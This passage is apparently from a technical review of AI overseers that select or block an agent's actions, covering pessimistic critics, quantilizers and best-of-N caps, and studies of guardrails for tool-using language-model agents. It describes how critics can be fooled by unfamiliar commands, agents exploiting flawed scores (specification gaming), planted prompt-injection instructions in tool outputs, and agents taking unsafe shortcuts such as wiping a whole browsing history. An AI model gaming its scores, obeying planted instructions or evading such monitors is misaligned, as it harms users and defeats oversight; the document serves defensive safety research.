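| Move backups to the scratch disk | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The overseer chooses the harmful scratch-disk command at κ = 0 and κ = 1. At κ = 2 it compresses logs, and at κ = 4 it chooses the cache because that is the most familiar option. If σ for the scratch-disk command were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the overseer would keep choosing it until κ reached 10. Avoiding harmful commands therefore depends on σ being large where the critic is wrong.

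When it is, a short argument shows why subtracting it works. Suppose every estimate is within κσ of the true value. Let *â* be the action with the highest lower bound and *a* any other action. Then

true value of *â* ≥ μ(*â*) − κσ(*â*) ≥ μ(*a*) − κσ(*a*) ≥ true value of *a* − 2κσ(*a*)

The overseer can lose at most 2κσ(*a*), which depends on how well the data cover the *good* action *a*. If it chose by μ alone, the bound would be κσ(*a*) + κσ(*â*), and a wide search tends to find an *â* with a very large σ.

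Jin, Yang and Wang (2021) proved the many-step version, in which the loss relative to the best policy is at most twice the uncertainty summed along the best policy's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) worked out how much data this approach needs. For a single choice, the expected loss shrinks roughly as √(C/*m*), where *m* is the number of logged actions and C measures coverage of the best action as one divided by its share of the logs. If the best command makes up a tenth of 100,000 records, the expected loss is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The logs needn't contain any examples of bad commands, as long as the overseer's uncertainty estimates for those commands are large enough to cover its possible errors.

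### A controller that searches several hundred actions

Chan, Evripidou and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated chemical reactor in November 2026, in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*. Every half hour, their controller sets a feed rate and a coolant temperature to bring the polymer concentration up to its target while holding the reactor at 350 K. It considers several hundred combinations and picks the one with the highest μ − κσ after subtracting a very small penalty for changing the previous settings.

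The critic is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for each prediction. Chan and colleagues trained it on 95 of 100 logged start-ups, all run by simple automatic controllers with randomly drawn settings, and kept five for testing. It predicts the return from taking one new action and then acting as those controllers usually did. Because it is trained on recorded returns, it needs no Bellman backups.

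With κ = 0, 13 of 15 runs failed. The coolant had stayed between 340 and 344 K in every logged start-up, but the controller raised it to the maximum of 400 K, and the reactor overheated to more than 550 K. The critic's estimate for this setting was moderate, because far from its data a Gaussian process falls back on an average, here the average return in the logs. At that moment the average was at least as high as the estimate for any familiar action, so the critic's failure to predict a bad result was enough to cause the overheating.

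With κ = 3, none of the 15 runs failed. The median return was 13,464, compared with 12,327 for the best historical run. Even with the search limited to familiar actions, the new controller outperformed the ones in the logs because it could combine good decisions from different start-ups.

A smaller κ also avoided failures with this critic, but the controller strayed further from the data. In the first 20 hours, the median share of steps outside the support was 42% at κ = 0.5 and 7.5% at κ = 3. Results were much worse with a second critic, which made a different assumption about how smoothly returns vary. At κ = 0.25, 12 of its 15 runs failed, and for κ between 0.5 and 2 the controller typically spent every step after the first 20 hours outside the support. Yet the two critics were almost equally accurate on the held-out start-ups, where 94% of results fell inside each critic's 95% intervals.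 Those start-ups came from the same operating practice as the training data, so they couldn't be used to test σ elsewhere. The critics' training also differed in other ways, so the smoothness assumption may not be the only cause of the second critic's worse results.

The evidence doesn't support κ = 3 as a general recommendation. Chan and colleagues chose it using the same three patterns of measurement noise on which they report results, and they ran their tests in one simulator, from one starting state.

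Setting κ = 3 also gives less protection in a search than it does for a single candidate. If the errors are normal, each lower bound fails 0.13% of the time. With 300 independent candidates, the chance that at least one bound fails is 1 − 0.9987³⁰⁰, or about one third. Keeping the risk for the whole list at 0.13% would require a κ of about 4.4. Neighbouring settings have similar errors, so the reactor's several hundred candidates are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

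The chance that at least one bound is wrong is one third, but the chance that the controller picks an action with a wrong bound is lower. If the Gaussian process described the uncertainty perfectly, the bound for the chosen action would fail only 0.13% of the time. Over a run of 200 steps, that would still give a 24% chance of at least one failed bound if the steps were independent. Far from the data, however, σ depends mostly on the model's assumptions, and a search for the highest μ − κσ favours actions for which σ is too small.

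The size of a penalty relative to the critic's score also matters. An earlier version of the controller used a different critic and penalised unfamiliar actions with a separate network. Across the possible settings, that penalty varied by 0.024 units and the critic's score by 247, so the penalty could do little more than break near-ties. Removing it still caused 4 of 15 runs to fail. An overseer that adds a familiarity score to its critic's score should check that the two are on comparable scales.

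### When several critics agree and are all wrong

Gaussian processes are hard to apply to text and images, so developers often train several neural networks and treat their disagreement as σ. MOPO also trains several networks, but each one predicts its own standard deviation, and the penalty uses the largest of these. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), MOPO's bound on the model's error is in practice a heuristic based on the ensemble, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the heuristic is.

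Kumar, Zhou and colleagues tested how much protection an ensemble gives when the learner always uses its lowest estimate. On one Hopper dataset, the lowest of two critics overestimated the policy's value by 3.7 million points, and the lowest of 20 was still 24,000 too high. On another dataset, the lowest of ten did worse than the lowest of four. These critics learned through Bellman backups, which let their errors grow over many rounds. An ensemble that predicts only immediate harm therefore wouldn't diverge like this, but its members could still all make the same error.

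Critics trained on the same logs have the same gaps. Suppose five critics overrate the scratch-disk command by an average of 0.5 because none of their training examples mentions the nightly wipe, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The overseer can measure the spread in the scores but not the error they share. Subtracting three standard deviations from the average score removes 0.3 and leaves the command overrated by 0.2. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a candidate, but critics can also agree on a candidate that their data don't cover.

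### Caution about harm reverses the signs

Many safety critics predict cost, such as the expected number of collisions, instead of value. A cautious critic then has to overestimate it. The overseer looks for the action with the lowest μ + κσ, takes the highest of several estimates instead of the lowest, and raises the predicted cost of unseen actions. If a developer copied a method designed for rewards without reversing its signs, unfamiliar actions would look the safest.

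Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced conservative safety critics of this kind in 2021. According to *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025), such critics tend to predict high costs almost everywhere. They then no longer separate dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones, so the agent can't tell which direction is safer. The paper's own critic is most cautious where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is above average. It measures uncertainty by how strongly its parameters depend on a given training example. For the most uncertain examples, it also creates artificial training targets by averaging the costs of nearby, less uncertain ones.

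When the predicted cost of a proposal exceeds a tolerance, the system's corrective overseer draws random variations on the proposal and runs the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that cost is also above the tolerance. The overseer has no fallback, and uncertainty affects only how the critic learns, not which variation the overseer chooses.

Bethell and colleagues report that their agent had about 40% fewer safety violations than one with no safety mechanism, on one task in which a simulated car has to press the right button. The older conservative critic had a slightly lower cost on this task (5.57 against 6.02) but also a lower reward (5.48 against 6.38). The new critic's clearest advantage was in completing tasks. In ten test runs per task after training, its agent always succeeded on the two button tasks, but its average costs were 15.9 and 13.6, far above the limit of 5. The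 conservative critic's agent succeeded in 70% and 80% of runs.

Minimising the critic's training loss as printed in this paper and in the conference version (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) would lower the predicted cost of randomly drawn actions, although the accompanying text describes raising it. Before using such a critic, a developer should check that it gives unfamiliar actions higher costs than familiar ones.

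Too much caution also hurts performance in reward methods. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the logs contain expert decisions. This may be acceptable for an overseer with a safe fallback, which would run the fallback more often. But in an emergency where no fixed response is safe, an overseer that rates every candidate as equally bad has no basis for choosing.

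### What could replace the logs in a language-model agent

A language model's own probabilities are a poor guide to whether the critic's training data cover a command. The model may assign a high probability to moving files to a scratch disk because people often do this, even if the critic's data include no server that wipes that disk every night. Restricting candidates to likely commands therefore only keeps out nonsense.

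The closest equivalent to the reactor's logs is a record of tool calls that ran, with the state of the system before each call, what changed, and whether anyone later had to undo it. Blocked commands don't belong in this record, because nobody knows what they would have done. The state of the system matters as much as the command. For example, deleting `/tmp/build` is harmless on most servers, but not on one where that path links to the backup folder.

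Chan and colleagues counted a step as outside the support if it was further from its ten nearest records than 99% of held-out steps were. For shell commands, the distance would have to reflect a command's effects, such as which files change, whether another copy exists and whether the change is reversible, rather than its wording. The critic from *Safe But Not Sorry* would have the same difficulty, because averaging the costs of similar-looking commands could assign a low cost to a command that deletes recent sessions if it resembles one that deletes old sessions.

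Where commands fall into clear types, counting past runs gives a usable bound on each type's rate of harm. If a type has run *m* times without harm, its true rate of harm is below about 3/*m* with 95% confidence, provided that the cases are independent and the next one resembles them. The limit is 10% after 30 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. An overseer choosing among 20 types needs all 20 bounds to hold at once, which raises each limit to about 6/*m*, so keeping the same limit takes only about twice as many records per type. The assumption that the next case resembles past ones is harder to meet, because rejected proposals tend to come from unusual situations, where even a command with 3,000 clean runs may have no relevant record.

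Any failures that occur should go back into the critic's training data. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, propose repairing the critic and the agent in turn, each time with newly found cases of unsafe behaviour. They point out that the old cases have to stay in the training set. Otherwise the critic may forget them as it learns new ones, which would let the agent return to its earlier behaviour. They have not tested the method. The overseer should leave a type of command out of the search until the records cover that type in the current situation, and use a fallback if no other commands remain.

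## Limiting selection among actions written by a language model

The records of past commands may be too sparse to show which ones the critic can judge. When a language model writes the candidates, the overseer can still limit the damage by capping how much its selection raises the probability of any command. This cap works however wrong the critic is.

### A cap that holds for any critic

Suppose the model writes N commands independently and the critic picks one. Let π(*a*) be the chance that a single draw gives command *a*, and *p*(*a*) the chance that the overseer runs it. As with the four draws in the opening example, each command has only N chances to appear, so

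*p*(*a*) ≤ N · π(*a*)

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that *a* does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all commands gives

expected harm after selection ≤ N · expected harm of a single draw

The proof assumes nothing about the critic's scores, so the bound holds even if an attacker wrote them. It also holds for groups of commands. If fifty different commands would lose the backups, and together they make up one in 1,000 of the model's draws, best-of-13 runs one of them at most 1.3% of the time. In the disk example with one trap per 1,000 commands, the exact figure is 1.29%, so the bound is very close to the actual rate when the critic ranks the worst commands highest.

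The draws have to be independent. If the agent revises its command after reading the critic's objection, each attempt comes from a new distribution. The chance of running *a* is then at most the sum of its average probabilities on each attempt, and the developer probably hasn't measured those probabilities for the later attempts.

### Drawing at random from the top fraction

Best-of-N makes poor use of this allowance because it most increases the probability of the highest-scoring commands, where a large error is most likely. If *u* is a command's percentile among the critic's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N · *u*^(N − 1). With N = 13, a command at the top becomes 13 times as likely, but one at the 90th percentile becomes only 3.7 times as likely.

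Jessica Taylor proposed a different rule, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the reference distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely, and all other actions get probability zero. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the reference distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. It adds that no other strategy with the same cap on harm scores better.

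In the disk example, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/13 has the same cap as best-of-13 and runs a trap equally often, 1.3% of the time. But it runs a good command 98.7% of the time, compared with 74% for best-of-13, because good commands fill almost all of the top thirteenth. The quantilizer needs more draws, however. An overseer can approximate it by drawing 130 commands and picking at random from the best ten. This method runs a good command about 96% of the time. The cap still holds because each command has 130 chances to appear and then at most one chance in ten of being picked.

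Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of true value. Suppose the critic overrates commands by *k* on average over the reference distribution and never underrates one. Then

true value of the choice ≥ its average score − *k*/*q*

With traps worth −10, the critic overrates each trap by 11.2, so *k* is 0.0112. The quantilizer's choice scores 1.003 on average, and subtracting 13 × 0.0112 leaves 0.857. An overseer could compare that figure with the value of its fallback and search only if the figure is higher.

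The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about underrating because *k* is an average, so commands that the critic underrates can cancel out commands that it overrates. If the critic may underrate a command by up to *c*, the guarantee falls by a further (1/*q* − 1) · *c*. With *q* = 1/13 and *c* = 0.05, the reduction is 0.6, which leaves 0.26. Carey proves that without a limit on underrating, quantilization never gives the best guarantee. A developer who bounds harm directly avoids this problem, since harm can't be negative.

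Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A car that had to reach a finish line was scored on being far to the right, a one-legged robot was scored on leaning forwards, and a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, for example, and the robot leaned over and fell. The quantilizers, which imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, got better true results than these agents on every task. The strictest quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball.

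### When the reference distribution is itself dangerous

Both guarantees limit harm to a multiple of the harm from a single unselected draw, so they are not useful if that harm is already large. If one candidate in 13 is unsafe, the cap for best-of-13 allows an unsafe command every time. In the hard situations considered earlier, a single draw from the agent is unsafe 95% of the time.

An overseer is unusually exposed to this problem because it searches only after rejecting a proposal. If the same model writes the candidates, they come from the same reading of the task that produced the rejected proposal. Text that an attacker has planted in a file can also make the model much more likely to write a harmful command. The cap wouldn't protect against this, because it would limit selection only relative to the altered distribution. A developer could have a separate model write the candidates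 from the user's instruction and the state of the server, without seeing the planted text.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of reference distribution. It also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that caps multiply over steps. Suppose the server loses its backups only after three unusual commands in a row. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% can make each command ten times as likely, and so the whole sequence 1,000 times as likely.

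### Why a small KL can hide a disaster

The KL divergence of best-of-N is the average logarithm of the density N · *u*^(N − 1) after selection:

KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log *u*]

After selection, log *u* averages −1/N, which gives the formula used earlier, log N − (N − 1)/N. The formula is exact when no two candidates tie and gives too high a value when some do.

KL divergence is a poor measure of how much a selection method can increase harm. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/13 has a KL divergence of log(1/*q*), or 2.56 nats, and can multiply harm by at most 13. Best-of-34 sampling has about the same KL divergence but can multiply harm by up to 34.

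The gap is much wider for rules that mainly raise the chance of one rare disaster, like the ruinous command in the earlier example that became 100 times as likely. If a rule raises a disaster's chance from one in a million to 1%, the KL is only 0.08 nats. The disaster is 10,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 10,000 is only about 9, and KL multiplies that by the disaster's new probability of 1%.

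The *chi-squared divergence* averages the squared change in the density ratio over the reference distribution:

χ² = ½ · E_π[(*p*(*a*)/π(*a*) − 1)²]

For the same disaster, chi-squared is about 50. Because chi-squared has no logarithm, a penalty on it strongly discourages raising a rare action's probability this far.

### Inference-time pessimism, step by step

Huang and colleagues built their method on this penalty. Inference-time pessimism looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

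average score under *p* − β · χ²

where β sets the strength of the caution. Let *w*(*a*) be the density ratio that the method gives to command *a*. Raising it slightly gains the command's score, *r*(*a*), and costs β · (*w*(*a*) − 1) in extra penalty. At the best solution the net gain must be the same for every command that keeps any probability, because otherwise the method could do better by shifting probability between them. It follows that *r*(*a*) − β · *w*(*a*) equals some constant λ, and so

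*w*(*a*) = max(0, (*r*(*a*) − λ)/β)

A command that scores below the threshold λ never runs. Above λ, a command's density ratio rises linearly with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it would rise exponentially.

The overseer then carries this out in three stages.

1. It draws N candidates, scores them, and finds the λ at which their weights average 1.
2. It works out M = (R − λ)/β, the largest weight any command could have, where R is the top of the scoring scale.
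3. It goes through a fresh set of N candidates in order, accepts each with probability *w*(*a*)/M, and runs the first one it accepts.

In the disk example, the average score is 0.6406. With β = 0.05, every type of command stays above the threshold, so λ is 0.6406 − 0.05, or about 0.591. The weights are 0.19 for ordinary commands, 8.2 for good ones and 12.2 for traps. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives a 16.9% chance of an ordinary command, 81.9% of a good one and 1.2% of a trap. If traps are worth 0, the expected true value is 0.920. Best-of-13 runs a trap about as often (1.3%), but its expected true value is 0.887 because it runs ordinary commands more often.

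The next table compares several settings when the overseer can draw as many candidates as each rule needs. The KL penalty uses the strength that works best when traps are worth 0.

| Rule | Setting | Trap runs | True value, trap worth 0 | True value, trap worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 13 | 1.3% | 0.887 | 0.758 |
| Best-of-N | N = 36 | 3.5% | 0.956 | 0.602 |
| Quantilizer | *q* = 1/13 | 1.3% | 0.987 | 0.857 |
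| KL penalty | β = 0.095 | 6.8% | 0.889 | 0.213 |
| Pessimism | β = 0.05 | 1.2% | 0.920 | 0.798 |
| Pessimism | β = 0.0406 | 1.5% | 0.985 | 0.837 |
| Pessimism | β = 0.0002 | 100% | 0 | −10 |

At β = 0.0406 the threshold reaches 0.6 and ordinary commands drop out. That setting is best for pessimism whether traps are worth 0 or −10, while the best N for best-of-N falls from 36 to 13. The safety of pessimism depends on β. In the last row, with almost no penalty and unlimited draws, it runs a trap every time. The quantilizer does best in this example partly because good commands are common and all equally good. If the one excellent command appeared once in 10,000 draws, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/13 would almost never run it.

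The guarantee for pessimism, leaving out constants, is that its regret is at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

with C and ε as in the bound for best-of-N. The second term is the price of caution and the third is the price of trusting the critic. They balance when β = ε/√C, and the total is then about √(C · ε²), which Huang and colleagues prove no method can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For the disk example, the formula gives a β of 0.012. At that setting a trap runs 2.6% of the time and the value is 0.974, so the theoretical choice is good without being the best.

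Once N is large enough, this bound no longer depends on it. Further draws make the estimate of λ more accurate and make the overseer more likely to accept a candidate before the draws run out. They don't change the target distribution, in which no command can be more than R/β + 1 times as likely as before. In best-of-N, by contrast, every extra draw also raises the corresponding limit. However, the bound only guarantees a minimum level of performance, so if the method starts above that minimum, its performance can still fall towards it as N grows.

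The method also needs a rule for when the overseer accepts none of the draws. In the disk example, it accepts about one draw in 12, so it rejects all 50 draws 1.4% of the time. The published algorithm then takes one more draw and returns it without selection, but Huang and colleagues defaulted to best-of-N in one of their comparisons. An overseer should return the extra draw, because best-of-N would bring back the search that the method is meant to restrain.

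In Huang and colleagues' tests with 8,192 candidates, the small critic that had lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 5.6% under best-of-N raised it by 0.9% under pessimism, a change within the margin of error. Across three sets of questions and four critics, pessimism had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also gave pessimism an advantage, because the researchers reported its best β but didn't tune N for best-of-N. They suspect the gap is small because the answers were simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N does nearly as well as pessimism.

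### A defence of best-of-N

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block reply that best-of-N looks inferior only because of how the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote, measures performance. They argue that nobody observes a numerical "true quality" for most language-model output, so the natural measure is win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a random draw from the reference distribution, with ties counting half. They likewise measure the critic's error by how often it puts a random pair of answers in the wrong order.

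Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier analysis's lower bound for best-of-N relied on a small set of rare answers that the critic badly misjudges. Such answers hardly affect win rate, because a rare answer takes part in few comparisons and each loss counts only once. Sriraman and Block also show that pessimism can do worse than their method on this measure by an arbitrarily large factor.

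Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, so they add a variant that penalises only the part of a density ratio that exceeds a limit M. The optimal policy under this penalty draws at random from the top 1/M of the reference distribution. This is a quantilizer with *q* = 1/M, though they derive it differently. In practice, the overseer draws N candidates and picks at random from the best N/M, rounded up. The bound on this method's win-rate regret has a term that grows with M and a 1/N term that shrinks as the overseer draws more candidates. They offer proofs but no experiments, and expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where people can tune N.

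The disk example shows that win rate can mislead an overseer because it doesn't account for the size of a loss. Win rate is highest at N = 38, where the chosen command beats a random one 91% of the time. This is true whether a trap wastes a little time or destroys the company's only backups, because the ranking of commands doesn't change. With traps worth −10, a developer who tuned N by win rate would make the server less safe than one who didn't search, since best-of-38 has an average true value of 0.58, compared with 0.63 for running the first candidate.

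Win rate would be reasonable for ranking commands that have already passed a separate check for serious harm and differ only in speed or tidiness. The variant's cap on harm follows from the limit M, not from win rate, so an overseer can use the variant without accepting the argument for it.

### Choosing the strength of the limit

Each of these rules has a number that someone must set. Three recent methods are meant to set or replace that number, each using a different kind of information.

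*HedgeTune*, by Khalaf and colleagues, needs the most information. A developer collects a sample of answers, each with the critic's score and a measure of true quality, such as a much stronger model's verdict. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and finds the N at which expected true quality stops rising. Increasing N shifts probability from percentiles below *e*^(−1/N) to those above it. For N = 36, the dividing line is the 97.3rd percentile, so the method in effect checks whether the top 2.7% of commands are still better than the ones they displace.

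With perfect data on the disk example, HedgeTune would find the right answer, 36. But a sample of 1,000 labelled commands has a 37% chance of containing no trap. In that case, measured quality would keep rising with N, and HedgeTune would recommend no limit. HedgeTune also assumes that quality has a single peak, which isn't true in the earlier example with an excellent but very rare command.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their tuning method on 60,000 summaries of one text, using a critic they had deliberately made wrong about the highest-scoring summaries. They tuned *soft best-of-N*, which picks among the candidates at random, with more weight on higher scores. When the critic was wrong about only the top 5%, the tuned version had about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N with around 50 or more candidates. They then used small critics trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with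 a quarter of the labels flipped, to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, tuning stopped the search near the peak. Where higher scores went with lower true quality throughout, the best setting was no selection.

The same researchers propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws one plus a Poisson-distributed number of candidates, with mean μ, and takes the best. When scores are evenly spread, its KL is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for a given average score. This makes it efficient under a KL limit, but a KL limit is the wrong safeguard against rare disasters. Best-of-Poisson can multiply the probability of a disaster by at most μ + 1, the average number of candidates. On the disk example, it does slightly worse than best-of-N at an average of 13 draws (0.880 against 0.887).

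The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) needs no labels. For each prompt, it uses the top scores among the candidates to estimate how closely they cluster near the maximum. When many candidates score close to the maximum, it cautiously weights candidates roughly in proportion to their scores. When high scores are rare, it weights candidates exponentially by score, which is closer to best-of-N. The estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and many overseers would draw fewer than that.

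Hsu and colleagues tested their method on maths, multiple-choice and chat questions with up to 1,024 candidates. In the curves they report, it avoided the decline of best-of-N and reached higher true quality than inference-time pessimism, which stopped improving early. However, their formula for pessimism leaves out the threshold λ. Without λ, the formula excludes no command with a positive score, and in the disk example it could make even a trap only 1.9 times as likely. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they compared the new method with a much more conservative one than Huang and colleagues had proposed.

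A deeper problem for an overseer is that Best-of-Tails uses only scores. A rare command with a very high score may be an excellent idea or a bad one that the critic overrates, and the method treats both the same way. It selects more aggressively for high scores when they are rare.

The penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution* comes from a small network trained to predict the activity of one of the critic's layers on typical answers. When the network's prediction for a new answer is far off, the answer is probably atypical, and the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from its score. This is the lower confidence bound from offline reinforcement learning, with prediction error in place of a standard deviation. Training the network requires prompts but no labels. It also requires access to the critic's layers, which developers who rent a critic through an API usually don't have.

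The test used a small language model, one critic and up to 512 candidates. The predictor was trained only on grade-school maths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | Critic alone, best N | Critic alone, N = 512 | Critic with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
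| Hard general reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On familiar questions, the penalty removed nearly all the damage from a wide search. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% compares the penalised critic at its best N with the plain critic at N = 512. The gain over the plain critic at its best N is 4.2%. On the two unfamiliar sets, the penalised critic with 512 candidates did worse than the plain critic with a well-chosen N, and picking the most typical answer without using the critic worked best.

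The predictor that reproduced the critic's layer most accurately gave lower final accuracy than simpler ones, apparently because it could also reproduce the layer on strange answers and so was less able to flag them. Final accuracy reached 81.0% when the predictor's target was the critic's own layer, but at most 74.9% when the target was a randomly initialised network, as in an older method.

### From written answers to tool calls

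The experiments with these selection methods all used text or reasoning questions, except Carey's, which used games and a simulated robot. The same cap on harm applies to tool calls, because it depends only on how the overseer draws and selects candidates. It covers every way of writing a harmful command and doesn't require a measure of distance between commands or a trustworthy critic. But the developer does need to estimate how often the model writes harmful commands in the situations where the critic rejects proposals.

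The accuracy figures apply much less well here. A wrong answer to a maths question scores zero, the same as a missing answer, so these tests never included anything like a trap worth −10. The guarantee for pessimism has the same gap as the bound for best-of-N, and stretching the scoring scale to include such a trap raises ε, which calls for a larger β.

Pessimism also depends on the size of the scores, whereas best-of-N and quantilizers use only their order. If a prompted critic gives most harmless commands 0.9 and a few 0.95, the gap may not mean anything, and β can't be set sensibly until someone has checked scores against outcomes. If the critic returns only "allow" or "block", most of these distinctions disappear, and a quantilizer and a strict form of pessimism both pick at random among the allowed commands.

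The caution penalty seems the least likely to transfer to shell commands. In the paper's example, the answer that the critic scored highest among 1,000 answers to a maths question was wordy, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty seems to have caught it because of its format. A command that moves the backup folder to a scratch disk has an ordinary format, and a predictor trained on typical commands would probably rate it as familiar. The predictor, like the measure of support for shell commands, would have to use the command's effects instead of its wording.

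## What has been measured in language-model agents

Several research groups have tested overseers on language-model agents that use tools. In most of these tests, the overseer sends a rejected action back and the agent writes another, so the search consists of revision attempts. The stated limits are three or fewer proposals per step.

### Three chances to write a safe plan

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD, an overseer that makes one of three decisions before each tool call. "Proceed" runs the call. "Refuse" makes the agent decline the task and ends the run. "Update" gives the agent a written analysis of the problem and prompts it to revise its plan. The overseer is a nine-billion-parameter language model trained to imitate a larger model's analyses of recorded agent runs.

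"Update" is for tasks that are partly legitimate. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction to call another tool. An overseer that could only refuse would stop the attack, but the user wouldn't get the summary.

The attempt limit K is 3. As the algorithm is written, this allows three checks, one on the original plan and two on revisions. If the third check also returns "update", the run ends and the action is never executed.

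Sun and colleagues paired 51 ordinary tasks with 40 instructions from an attacker, which they placed either in the user's request or in a tool's output. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool even once. Averaged over four agents and both placements, TRIAD cut attack success from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised completion of the original task from 28.45% to 68.60%.

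The overseer rarely used all the revisions it was allowed (K = 3). Over 12,075 planning rounds, the critic asked for an update 1,885 times. Of these cases, 93.4% ended in "proceed" or "refuse" after one revision and another 4.1% after two. Only 2.5%, or about 47 cases, reached the limit, so a larger K could have changed very little. Sun and colleagues justify K = 3 with these counts rather than by comparing attack success at different limits. The counts also combine "proceed" with "refuse" and don't show how many of the accepted revisions were safe.

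One comparison suggests that revision lets more attacks succeed. With the same K, the specially trained critic led the agent to refuse 20% of the time, compared with 57% for the critic without that training. Task completion was higher with the trained critic (69% versus 26%), but so was attack success (10.4% versus 5.5%). Training made the critic more likely to ask for a revision, but it also changed the critic's judgement in other ways, so the extra successful attacks may not come from the extra revisions.

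### What the critic tells the agent

*ToolSafe* (2026) describes an earlier overseer of the same kind. Its critic judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to a third party's attack, and whether the tool call is safe. According to Sun and colleagues, the agent then gets mainly a generic hint to try safer tool calls. They tested ToolSafe on three of their four agents and also put its critic into TRIAD's loop. The table averages their results over those three agents and both placements of the attack.

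| Overseer | Attack success | Original task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 20.1% |
| ToolSafe | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| TRIAD's loop with ToolSafe's critic | 8.1% | 10.9% |
| TRIAD | 9.1% | 67.3% |

With ToolSafe's critic, the same loop and the same K rescued few tasks. A revision budget therefore helps little unless the critic asks for revisions and explains what to change. ToolSafe's critic did better in a separate test on another set of planted attacks, where *StepGuard* (2026) reports that the critic cut attack success from 25.1% to 6.2% while task completion rose from 89.7% to 92.8%.

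A critic can also fail to notice the danger, and then its budget hardly matters. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave their overseer the same budget as TRIAD, at most two retries after the first proposal. They modified 45 desktop tasks so that each had a tempting unsafe shortcut. For example, an agent asked to clear a user's YouTube history could delete the whole browsing history instead.

Without the overseer, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again completed 28 safely, while 15 ended unsafely and two reached the retry limit. The overseer turned one unsafe run into a safe success and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. Its critic judged about 80% of actions correctly in the full set of single-action tests but only 50% of those from the modified tasks, and the overseer can't ask for a better action when its critic accepts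 an unsafe one.

Two other studies had different results on how well agents recover after a rejection. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found that in 31 plan revisions, no agent switched to a different unsafe tool call, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small models on airline and retail tasks. The overseer intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation.

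### How much control to give a prediction

The most detailed study of how an overseer should guide an agent appeared in November 2026. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used a *world model*, here a language model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action. They compared three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgement.
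- **Prediction as advice.** The agent can ask for a prediction, but decides for itself whether to ask and whether to change its action.
- **Prediction as a constraint.** The overseer checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then gets feedback and writes a revision, which the overseer checks again, until a configured budget runs out.

The settings differ in how much control the prediction has over the agent, not in the size of the revision budget.

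Zhao and colleagues ran four models as agents in two environments, with each model also serving as its own world model. One environment has digital office tasks with rules about tools, files and information, such as removing personal details before publishing a report. The other has simulated household tasks, such as turning off a fan before cleaning it. The next table shows how the results changed, in percentage points or points out of 100, from no prediction to prediction as a constraint.

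| Agent | Office: rule adherence | Office: task completion | Household: confirmed safe success | Household: task success | Household: failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 | −3.6 | +1.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 | −4.5 | +0.3 |
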